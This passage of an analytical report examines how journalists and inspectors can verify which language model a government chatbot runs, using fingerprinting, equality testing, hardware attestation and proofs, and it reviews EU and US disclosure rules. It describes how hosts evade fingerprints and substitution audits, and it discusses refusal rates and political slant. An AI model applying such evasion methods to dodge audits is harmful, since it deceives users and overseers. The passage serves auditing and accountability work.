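Some developers plant another kind of fingerprint by training the model, before release, to give an unusual answer to a secret question. Later, they ask a suspect service that question. This needs only the chat window, but the developer has to plan it in advance.

Planted fingerprints often fail to survive ordinary fine-tuning. *EverTracer* (2025) reports that further training on common datasets cut the success rate of one scheme, HashChain, to nearly zero, and that of another to zero on some Llama models. *PREE* (2025) presents a sturdier fingerprint that worked more than 92 percent of the time at first and stayed above 50 percent after fine-tuning. In these tests, nobody was trying to avoid detection. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) reports that an uncooperative host could bypass ten recent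 schemes while keeping the model useful.

This kind of fingerprint is meant to survive fine-tuning, so even a perfect one would prove where the model came from but not whether the ministry has retrained it. A fragile fingerprint would be more useful to the journalist, because its disappearance would suggest that something had changed.

### Model Equality Testing

When outsiders can only ask questions, they have to compare answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from a service and from a reference copy. They take two answers to one prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token. If *P* stands for the reference copy, *Q* for the service and *a* for the average count, the statistic is

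*D* = *a*(*P*, *P*) + *a*(*Q*, *Q*) − 2*a*(*P*, *Q*).

*D* measures how much more the answers agree within each source than across the two. Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 positions on average, two answers from the service at 14, and one answer from each source at 9. Then *D* is 12 + 14 − (2 × 9) = 8. If both sources ran the same model with the same settings, *D* would be close to zero. To judge whether chance alone could produce a value as large as 8, the tester can pool the answers, then repeatedly split them at random into two groups and recalculate *D*.

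With about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent against quantised and watermarked models, meaning it detected them about that often. It also detected fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 training examples. This worked even when the training examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A journalist might therefore detect political retraining without guessing which subjects the ministry had changed.

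In summer 2024 the team tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's open-weight Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's services failed every test, and its Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses as a conflict of interest that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed.

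Later work found that the test can miss real substitutions and also flag honest services. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that when a substitute model wrote only 20 percent of the answers, the test flagged the service about 5 percent of the time, no more often than chance. The same model can also give noticeably different answers on different reputable hosts. In *CertClaim* (2026), the test wrongly flagged 4 of 36 honest services in one setting, which involved a closed OpenAI model in a coding tool, while a rival method, LLMmap, wrongly flagged 7.

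*KBF* (2026) tests a newer method that detects substituted models by asking questions at the edge of what a model knows. In this trial, run by the method's developers, it caught all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. In the setting from *CertClaim*, it caught only 86 percent of substitutions, again with no false alarms.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with differences between honest hosts, which choose their own sampling settings and often add a default system prompt without announcing it. Once the researchers allowed for these differences, Model Equality Testing had zero power to detect a host that replaced 10 percent of answers, given 200 requests. The paper's own method measures how improbable each answer is under the claimed model, corrects for any shift that affects all answers together, and counts the answers that remain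 far too improbable. It flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9 percent of the time. It detected 10 percent substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings, but never in one setting where the substitute was an earlier version of the same model. An audit cost under 16 cents and took a few minutes of computing.

These methods are designed to catch a host that saves money by using a cheaper model. A ministry with a slanted system prompt is a different problem. *API-TAIL* treats default system prompts as legitimate and tries to cancel out their effect. A more sensitive test such as Gao's would probably flag the ministry's chatbot even if its prompt only asked for polite, short answers, so the journalist has to ask political questions to find political slant.

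### Sixty questions and a reference copy

Suppose the journalist puts 60 political questions to the chatbot and to a reference copy. The copy refuses 3 of them (5 percent) and the chatbot 18 (30 percent). The standard error of the difference, which measures how much chance alone would typically move it, is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 60 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 60) ≈ 0.066.

The gap of 0.25 is about 3.8 standard errors. If the two systems refused equally often, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one in a thousand such tests.

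The calculation assumes 60 independent questions. If the journalist wrote three wordings of each of 20 questions, and the three wordings nearly always got the same response, the sample would effectively be only 20 observations, and the gap would shrink to 2.2 standard errors. Sixty questions would also be too few to detect a smaller change. A rise in refusals from 5 to 10 percent would be only about one standard error, and the journalist would need roughly 500 questions for that rise to reach three standard errors.

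Harmless questions provide a control. If the chatbot also refuses 30 percent of questions about passports and the copy refuses 5 percent, the ministry has probably built an overcautious service. If both refuse 5 percent of the passport questions, the difference is specific to political questions.

Even then, the journalist has found a difference in behavior but not its cause. The ministry's statement might be literally true, since a restrictive prompt could produce the difference with unmodified weights. The journalist can't infer intent from the numbers either.

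In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examine private resellers that claim to offer mostly closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. Of 24 services they tested, 11 failed a check designed to identify the model. They treat a match with a different model as evidence of substitution but not proof, and they draw no conclusion about the operator's intent.

Matching refusal rates would not rule out omissions. To find those, the journalist would have to score both systems' answers for completeness, as in the pension law example.

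### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation could connect the files that the inspector checked to the answer that the citizen reads. It uses processors that can run software in a protected area, where the machine's other software cannot read or alter it. The process has four main steps:

1. When the protected area starts, the processor hashes the software it loads.
2. The software hashes the model's weights and refuses to start if they don't match an expected value written into its code.
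3. A user's device sends a random number. The processor signs that number, the hash of the software and the key for the user's encrypted connection, using a secret key that the chip's manufacturer built in.
4. The device checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of software whose code outsiders have read.

The random number stops the ministry from replaying an old report, and the connection key ties the report to the machine that is answering. Few citizens would compare hashes themselves, but an app from a newspaper or a consumer group could do it for them. The ministry's own web page could not do this convincingly, because the ministry controls what the page shows.

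How much the hardware slows a model depends heavily on how well engineers set it up. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4 to 8 percent loss of throughput (text produced per second) on Nvidia's H100 chip. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that users waited 21 to 30 percent longer. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a loss of 1 to 3 percent with a good configuration and 30 to 40 percent with standard software settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology. *EnclaveX* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the protected mode and reports that attestation itself added nothing measurable.

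A service that now needs 100 chips would need about 103 with a 3 percent loss and 167 with a 40 percent loss. If the loss is only 3 percent, cost is a weak reason for a national service to refuse.

Users still have to trust the chip manufacturer, which for a foreign ministry will usually be an American company, and trust that nobody has extracted the secret key. The ministry owns the machine and can open the case, so it has more ways to attack it than a remote hacker does.

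### The prompt, the filter and the index

An attestation that covers only the weights would support the ministry's claim, but the citizen would learn little from it about the answer. The software could read its system prompt from an ordinary file outside the protected area, and an official could then edit that file daily without invalidating any attestation report.

To prevent this, the ministry would have to include hashes of everything that shapes the answer:

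- the weights;
- the system prompt, with any variants for particular users or regions;
- the filter, with its rules and thresholds;
- the retrieval index and the program that ranks its pages;
- the sampling settings, and the rule that decides which model gets each question.

Some of these change often. A search index may gain pages every day, and each update changes its hash. The ministry could publish every new hash in a log that allows no deletions, as Sigstore does for signatures, so an inspector could later find out which version was in use on election day.

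Hashes also have to refer to something outsiders can read. If the prompt is secret, its hash proves only that the same secret text is still in use. An inspector could read it in confidence and publish a finding, but the citizen would have to trust the inspector. Publishing the prompt would let the journalist run it on a reference copy of the model. If the service searches the open web, no hash can cover the whole index, but the software could record and sign the pages it retrieves for each answer.

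### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A mathematical proof could remove the need to trust a chip manufacturer. The ministry would publish a commitment to the weights, a short value that ties it to those exact weights without revealing them. With each answer, its computer would produce a proof that the answer came from those weights and the given input. Anyone could check the proof with far less computation than it took to produce.

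Producing the proof is the slow part. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. Proof systems have improved since then, but a chatbot uses a far larger model and makes a separate prediction for every token, so attestation is the more practical choice for a public service for now. A proof that covered only the weights, like an attestation that covered only the weights, would also leave the prompt, the retrieved pages and the filter unverified.

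### A ministry that declines, or owns the certifier

Most of these methods depend on the ministry:

| Method | What the ministry must supply | Who can use it | What a good result establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed hashes | its files | inspector | the files are the developer's |
| Training records | its logs and data | inspector | how it changed the model, if the logs are complete |
| Lineage test | its weights | inspector, or journalist if the weights are public | which model the file descends from |
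| Planted fingerprint | access to the chat | the original developer | descent from that developer's model |
| Comparison with a reference copy | access to the chat and the model's name | journalist | no large difference on the questions asked |
| Attestation of every component | suitable hardware, published code and prompt | anyone with an independent app | which model and settings produced the answer |
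| Proof of inference | a proof with each answer | anyone with an independent app | the same, without trust in a chip manufacturer |

A government with something to hide can decline to supply these things. The usual reply is that a refusal is itself informative, but how informative depends on what honest governments do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one ministry in five has slanted its chatbot. Nine in ten of those decline attestation, and so do three in ten honest ones, because of cost, secrecy rules or habit. The chance that a ministry that declines has slanted its chatbot is then

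(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43 percent.

That is about twice the starting figure, but still below 50 percent. If attestation became so cheap and common that only one honest ministry in twenty declined it, the probability would be 82 percent. A refusal is therefore weak evidence today, but would be stronger evidence once many public services had accepted the check.

Upstage opened its records within a day because its place in a government programme depended on them. A ministry that reports only to its own government may face no such pressure to open its records, and readers who get all their news from that government may never hear that the ministry declined to do so.

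A government can also accept the check but control whoever performs it, as Russia's draft rules for its values test would allow. Attestation is harder to control because the signature comes from the chip manufacturer. But a state could require domestic chips whose secret keys it holds, or appoint the only people allowed to read the code. If a slanted service can easily get a certificate, its ministry has no reason to refuse the check, and the public learns little from either a certificate or a refusal.

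The best protection against a captured certifier is evidence that anyone can reproduce. Someone in another country can hash a public model, run modelDNA on published weights or repeat the journalist's 60 questions. Repeating the questions requires the least cooperation from a ministry, but the ministry could still block foreign users, require a login or answer known testers differently. Where it is safe, citizens could get around this by asking the questions from their own accounts and sharing the answers. A ministry could also stop naming its model. The journalist would then not know which reference copy to compare it with, but the ministry would have given up its claim to run an unmodified public model.

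## Disclosure duties for those who change a model

Unless a law requires disclosure, a ministry can refuse the technical checks that would reveal which model answers its citizens. The European Union's AI Act covers some organisations that modify models. US federal rules require the models that agencies buy to be truthful and neutral. Swiss public universities voluntarily publish nearly everything about their Apertus model. But none of these arrangements requires a government to tell the public what it changed when it retrains an open-weight model for a few hours or rewrites its system prompt. Russia's values test and China's content rules regulate political answers, but in the state's favor.

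### The EU's one-third threshold

Under the AI Act, an organisation that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the market is the model's "provider". Providers must document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Someone who modifies another organisation's model takes on these duties only if they become the provider of the new version. The Act doesn't specify when that happens, but under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is that the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original training.

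Computing is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. When the number of parameters stays the same, it cancels out, and only the tokens matter. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, so for further training on 6.4 million,

6.4 million / 2 trillion = 0.0000032, or about 0.0003 percent.

That is about twice the amount of Chinese state news that made Llama 2's answers more favorable to China's government. To reach a third, a ministry would need about 667 billion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as many.

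A modifier who cannot find out or estimate how much computation went into training the original model uses a fixed threshold instead. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the threshold is a third of 10^23 operations. Fine-tuning Llama 2 13B on 6.4 million tokens takes about 5 × 10^17 operations, some 67,000 times less.

The threshold is deliberately high. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, so that most developers can build on existing models without heavy paperwork. A threshold low enough to cover the Llama 2 experiment would also cover hobbyists and any team that trained a model on its country's statutes. But the amount of computing used in training is a poor measure of political effect, and a new system prompt, filter or search index requires no training. The underlying test doesn't help much either, because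 a model that gives a different account of an election is no more general or capable than before.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also expects to revisit its approach as modifications grow larger. Even if a ministry did become a provider, it would have to document only its own changes and the data it added. Most of that documentation would go to the authorities on request, or to companies building on the model, and the public would see only the summary of training content. The ministry might also argue that the rules don't apply, because they cover models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity" and its chatbot is a free public service.

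### Other EU duties for a public chatbot

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems, such as chatbots, separately from the models inside them. A public authority that develops a chatbot in-house and puts it into service under its own name is the system's provider, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The authority must therefore make sure that users know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious, and that software can detect that the text is AI-generated. An open-source licence doesn't exempt the authority from these duties.

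The Act also requires a label on AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The label discloses only that a machine wrote the text. The rule normally does not cover a chatbot's answers. One of the European Commission's examples of unpublished text is a news summary that only the user who asked for it can see. By that reasoning, a ministry could give a million people the same slanted account of a court ruling, one at a time, without publishing anything. If it posted the account on its website, the ministry would have to label it, unless an official had checked the substance and someone took editorial responsibility.

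Two other parts of the Act come closer to covering political slant. One is the ban on harmful manipulation and deception, which the European Commission's *AI Act* lists first among banned practices. It applies only if a system distorts people's decisions in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Someone who read a one-sided explanation of a pension reform would struggle to show this.

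The Act also treats AI systems as high-risk if their provider intends them to influence an election or how people vote. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives the example of a chatbot that political actors use to persuade voters to support a candidate or policy. It excludes a politically neutral chatbot that tells voters on behalf of election authorities when and where to vote. A ministry's slanted explanatory model falls between these two examples.

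The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* explains that the Commission's draft guidelines would decide such cases by intent, whether a party or a ministry ran the chatbot. But intent is hard to establish, because the Act defines a system's purpose largely by the provider's own instructions, advertising and documentation, and a ministry would naturally describe its chatbot as a source of information.

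The organisation, which works on election integrity, also points to a less prominent passage in the draft. Under it, a general-purpose chatbot with no safeguard against answering election questions might count as a voter advice tool, which is high-risk. A cautious ministry could respond by blocking all questions about elections, so refusals like those on America.gov could occur in Europe for purely legal reasons.

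These high-risk rules do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The dates below follow the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, and the Commission's FAQ.

| Applies from | Rule | Does it concern political slant? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | ban on harmful manipulation and deception | only if significant harm results or is likely |
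| 2 August 2025 | duties of model providers, enforceable with fines since 2 August 2026 | no |
| 2 August 2026 | users must know they are talking to an AI; new systems must mark their output | no |
| 2 December 2026 | marking extends to systems that were on the market before August | no |
| 2 December 2027 | high-risk rules, including those for systems meant to influence votes | yes, if the provider intends that influence |

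Existing public systems may have longer to comply. An analysis of the draft, datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, gives 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. The Act also lets each member state decide how far regulators can fine public bodies, so a government has a say in the fines its own ministries could face.

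### The US order on "woke AI"

American federal rules deal with slant directly, but only when the government is a customer. On 23 July 2025 Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It allows agencies to buy only language models that suppliers developed according to two principles:

- Truth-seeking: models should answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty.
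- Ideological neutrality: models should be nonpartisan, and developers should not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

A supplier can meet the second principle by being open about such judgments, for example by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations. Under the order, officials are to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. If a supplier breaks the terms and fails to fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier the cost of removing the model.

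The details came in December 2025 from the director of the White House budget office. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request at least four things from every supplier: its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. An agency can also ask for more, including:

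- training steps that affect factual accuracy;
- system prompts and the kinds of output that filters block;
- the results and methods of bias tests, such as paired political questions;
- training that took place abroad, and changes made to comply with a foreign government's rules;
- prompts, filters or fine-tuning that a reseller added to another company's model.

The last two items would help anyone buying an adapted Chinese model. But the requirements don't cover models that an agency acquires under a free, open-source licence. Vought only advises agencies to set up their own checks before using such models. So an agency that downloaded DeepSeek-R1 would not have to find out how Chinese rules had shaped it.

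The rules require little disclosure of an agency's own changes to a model. They apply to a purchased model no matter how the agency later modifies it, but the information goes from the supplier to the agency. Nothing requires the agency to disclose its own system prompt. Under the guidance, an agency that develops a model itself should document the training, evaluation, controls and use of feedback, but it does not have to publish any of this. It is unclear whether fine-tuning a downloaded model counts as developing one. A footnote on public chatbots suggests that agencies may want more documentation from suppliers of public-facing models.

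In the case of America.gov, if Google or xAI had built in an instruction to refuse questions about the 2020 result, the General Services Administration could have objected that the model failed to put historical accuracy first. But if the agency wrote the instruction itself, no supplier broke its contract. The order gives citizens no rights they could enforce in court, and the guidance expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

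### The arguments over the American rules

The order says that AI influences how people learn and find information, and that if developers build an ideology into a model, its answers become less accurate and users may not know why. It cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images. It also says the government should be hesitant to regulate the private market, but distinguishes this from choosing what to buy with public money. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that Vought presented the guidance as a way to increase trust in AI.

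The order sensibly lets suppliers comply through disclosure, so officials don't have to dictate one correct answer to every disputed question, as Russia's reference answers might. But it names only one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism in its definition. An official could use that definition to object to an accurate answer about research on discrimination, which would give a supplier that wants federal contracts a reason to avoid the subject.

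In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) supports the aim of neutral models but criticizes the means. Suppliers test their own models, the guidance sets no minimum level of detail for their summaries, and user complaints may reach only the supplier. The public does not see the documents. Agencies need to revise existing contracts only where practicable, although the government had already signed with most major developers. xAI's contract, for example, began in September 2025, runs for 18 months and charges 42 cents per agency.

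Hickok's organisation and others had warned the budget office that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing its statements about South Africa and the Holocaust. In March 2026, Hickok objected that the administration was expanding its use of Grok anyway. Six months later, Grok was one of the two models behind America.gov.

Hickok also objects that language models have no mechanism for establishing facts, but this is less convincing because retrieval can provide one. America.gov, for example, cited the National Archives for the electoral vote. The gaps in disclosure are more serious because they prevent outsiders from knowing whether an agency has restricted a model that would otherwise give the right answer.

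### What Apertus makes public

The Apertus models come from two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the country's national supercomputing centre. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Besides the weights, the project released the training code, the scripts that assemble the training data, copies of the model saved during training, and its evaluation tools. It also published the Swiss AI Charter, a set of principles it used to train the model's answers on contested subjects.

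When Apertus came out in September 2025, Swisscom, a telecoms company majority-owned by the Swiss state, offered it to business customers, and the non-profit Public AI hosted it for the general public. Neither service involves a government explaining its own laws, so Apertus is more a test of what a developer can disclose than of how a ministry would use it.

Anyone with open weights can already question a model and compare it with altered versions. The extra material allows several other checks:

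- **Sources.** Outsiders can search the training text for a government's standard phrases. With Llama 3.1, whose data are private, researchers could only test whether the model reproduced known articles. Much of Apertus's text comes from the FineWeb collections, where Li and colleagues counted pages from state media, so an outsider could check how many of those pages remained after filtering.
- **Timing.** If the finished model describes an event in a government's terms, the saved copies can show when in training this began, and so which data to examine.
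- **Rules.** A reader can compare the model's answers with the charter, and can also dispute the charter itself.

They could in principle repeat the training as well, but at great expense. By the estimate used for Llama 2, the large version needed about

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

A chip performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would take about 500 years to repeat the initial training. Repeating the later fine-tuning of the small version is far more realistic, and most political training of an existing model would happen at that stage.

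This openness covers only the original model. A ministry could download Apertus, train it on the ministry's own press releases and advertise the result as a chatbot built on a fully transparent model. The claim would be true, but the charter and the published data would no longer account for the chatbot's answers. Auditors could at least compare those answers with the original model's, which is unusually well documented.

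### Licences and deceptive political use

Some of the most useful open-weight models come with almost no restrictions on use. DeepSeek-R1 is released under the MIT licence and Apertus under Apache 2.0, and neither licence forbids political deception. Apache 2.0 does require anyone who distributes modified files to state prominently that they changed them. But a ministry that runs a modified model as a chatbot doesn't distribute the files, so the licence doesn't require it to tell users about the changes.

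Other developers do forbid deception. Meta's policy for Llama 2 prohibits intentionally misleading people, including by creating or promoting disinformation, and Google's terms for Gemma 3 prohibit content intended to misinform. Neither would easily cover an answer made of true sentences that omits a court ruling. Under EU rules, a licence must generally allow any use to qualify for the Act's exemptions for open-source models, though it may restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A narrow ban on deceiving voters could plausibly be one of these permitted restrictions.

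Enforcing such a ban against a state would be very difficult. Someone would have to discover the deception and prove that it was intentional. Citizens are not parties to the licence and usually cannot sue under it. The developer can end the licence and demand that the ministry delete the model. In its Gemma terms, Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but this has little effect on a copy on a government's own server.

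A lawsuit might not help either. A government's own courts may be unwilling to rule against it, and foreign courts generally grant states immunity, except in commercial dealings or when a state has waived it. Meta could argue that a ministry that accepted a licence under Californian law fits one of these exceptions, but even if it won, it would have to get a foreign government to obey. A copyright claim against the US government can bring compensation but not an order to stop. A developer that hopes to sell other products in the country also has little reason to sue.

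Licences have more force against the private companies that governments hire. A contractor or cloud host may have offices and assets in a country whose courts would enforce the terms, and it may want to keep using the developer's later models. For outside testers, however, the most useful term may be an attribution requirement rather than one about deception. The licence for Llama 3.1 requires any service that uses the model to display the words "Built with Llama". If a ministry complied, a journalist would know which family of models to compare its chatbot with, though not what the ministry had changed.
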